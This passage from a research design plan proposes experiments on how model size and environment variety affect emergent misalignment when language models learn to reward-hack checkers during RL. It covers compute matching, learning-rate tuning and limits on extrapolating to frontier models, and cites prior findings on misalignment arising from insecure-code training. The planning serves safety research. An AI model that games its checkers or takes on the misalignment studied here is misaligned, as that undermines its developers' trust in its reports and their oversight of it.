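With equal updates, the largest model uses about 4.6 times as much compute as the smallest. The experimenter can check whether this matters by continuing the smallest model's 16 runs on hackable checkers, without descriptions, to about 4,600 updates. This adds about 17% to the compute of the full design. The experimenter can then use the checkpoint at 1,000 updates to compare models at equal updates, and the final checkpoint to compare them at equal compute. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* made a similar check of its results on task success and found that equalizing tokens or FLOPs changed the exponents for environments and tasks by at most 0.01.

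It is hard to predict how much the extra updates would affect misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from supervised fine-tuning usually appeared late, after the models had learned most of the task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had reached 93% of its final skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, but showed no significant misalignment yet. GRPO may behave differently, because updates nearly stop once a model hacks almost every time. In *Shallow Beliefs*, misalignment in the document-trained models did stay flat from that point on. If the same happens here, extra updates should have little effect on runs that already hack almost every time, and much more on runs that haven't yet found a hack.

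Learning rates are a bigger risk, because a single rate for all model sizes may be too high for one model and too low for another. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used a default rate of 0.000001 for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, while *Shallow Beliefs* used 0.0001 for a 70-billion-parameter model with a different training method. A poorly chosen rate could substantially distort a safety result. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, it kept 97.7% of its task performance but lost 76.5% of its misalignment.

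It is therefore better to tune the learning rate separately for each model size, on patched checkers, and choose the rate that raises the true reward fastest without making training unstable. The safety tests should play no part in this choice, because picking the rate that produces the clearest misalignment at each size would bias the result. Each size should then keep its rate in every cell. Four short trials at each of the three sizes would add 12 runs. A few more runs of the largest model at half and double its chosen rate would show whether the main result depends on the tuning.

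### From 32 billion parameters to frontier models

A clear interaction between model size and environment variety from 7 to 32 billion parameters would show that the two can reinforce each other, but it would not give a reliable forecast for a model with a trillion parameters. The experiment covers 2.2 doublings of size, and a trillion parameters is 7.2 doublings above the smallest model, so any error in the estimated interaction grows more than threefold. Extending the trend in the invented table to a trillion parameters implies that moving from 8 to 64 environments multiplies the odds of misalignment by about 350, which is hardly credible.

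A null result would be even harder to extend to frontier models. If emergent misalignment from RL followed the pattern Schreiber and Goldstein saw with insecure code, it would appear consistently only above 200 billion parameters, and every model in the experiment would be smaller than that. Their medical results make a fixed threshold less plausible, however, and both sets of results come from supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, stayed almost free of broad misalignment in RL, so size alone is evidently not sufficient. Frontier models also differ from Qwen2.5-Coder in their reasoning training, safety training and length of RL runs.

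The experimenter can at least test the extrapolation within the available range by fitting the statistical model to the results at 7 and 14 billion parameters and publishing a prediction for 32 billion before training at that size. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* did this for task success. From runs at 4 and 8 billion parameters, it predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model with more compute, and the measured rate was 51.3%. Misalignment varies much more between runs than task success does, so a match this close would be partly luck, but a large miss would be a good reason not to extrapolate further.

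A company could then add a row for its own model. To measure the effect of variety at that size, it would need only the two hackable cells, provided that all runs started from one checkpoint and used the same environment sets as the other rows. With four runs per cell and a variation of 7 points between runs, it could detect a difference of roughly 14 points or a little more. Adding the two patched cells would double the number of runs and let the company test whether hacking caused the effect.
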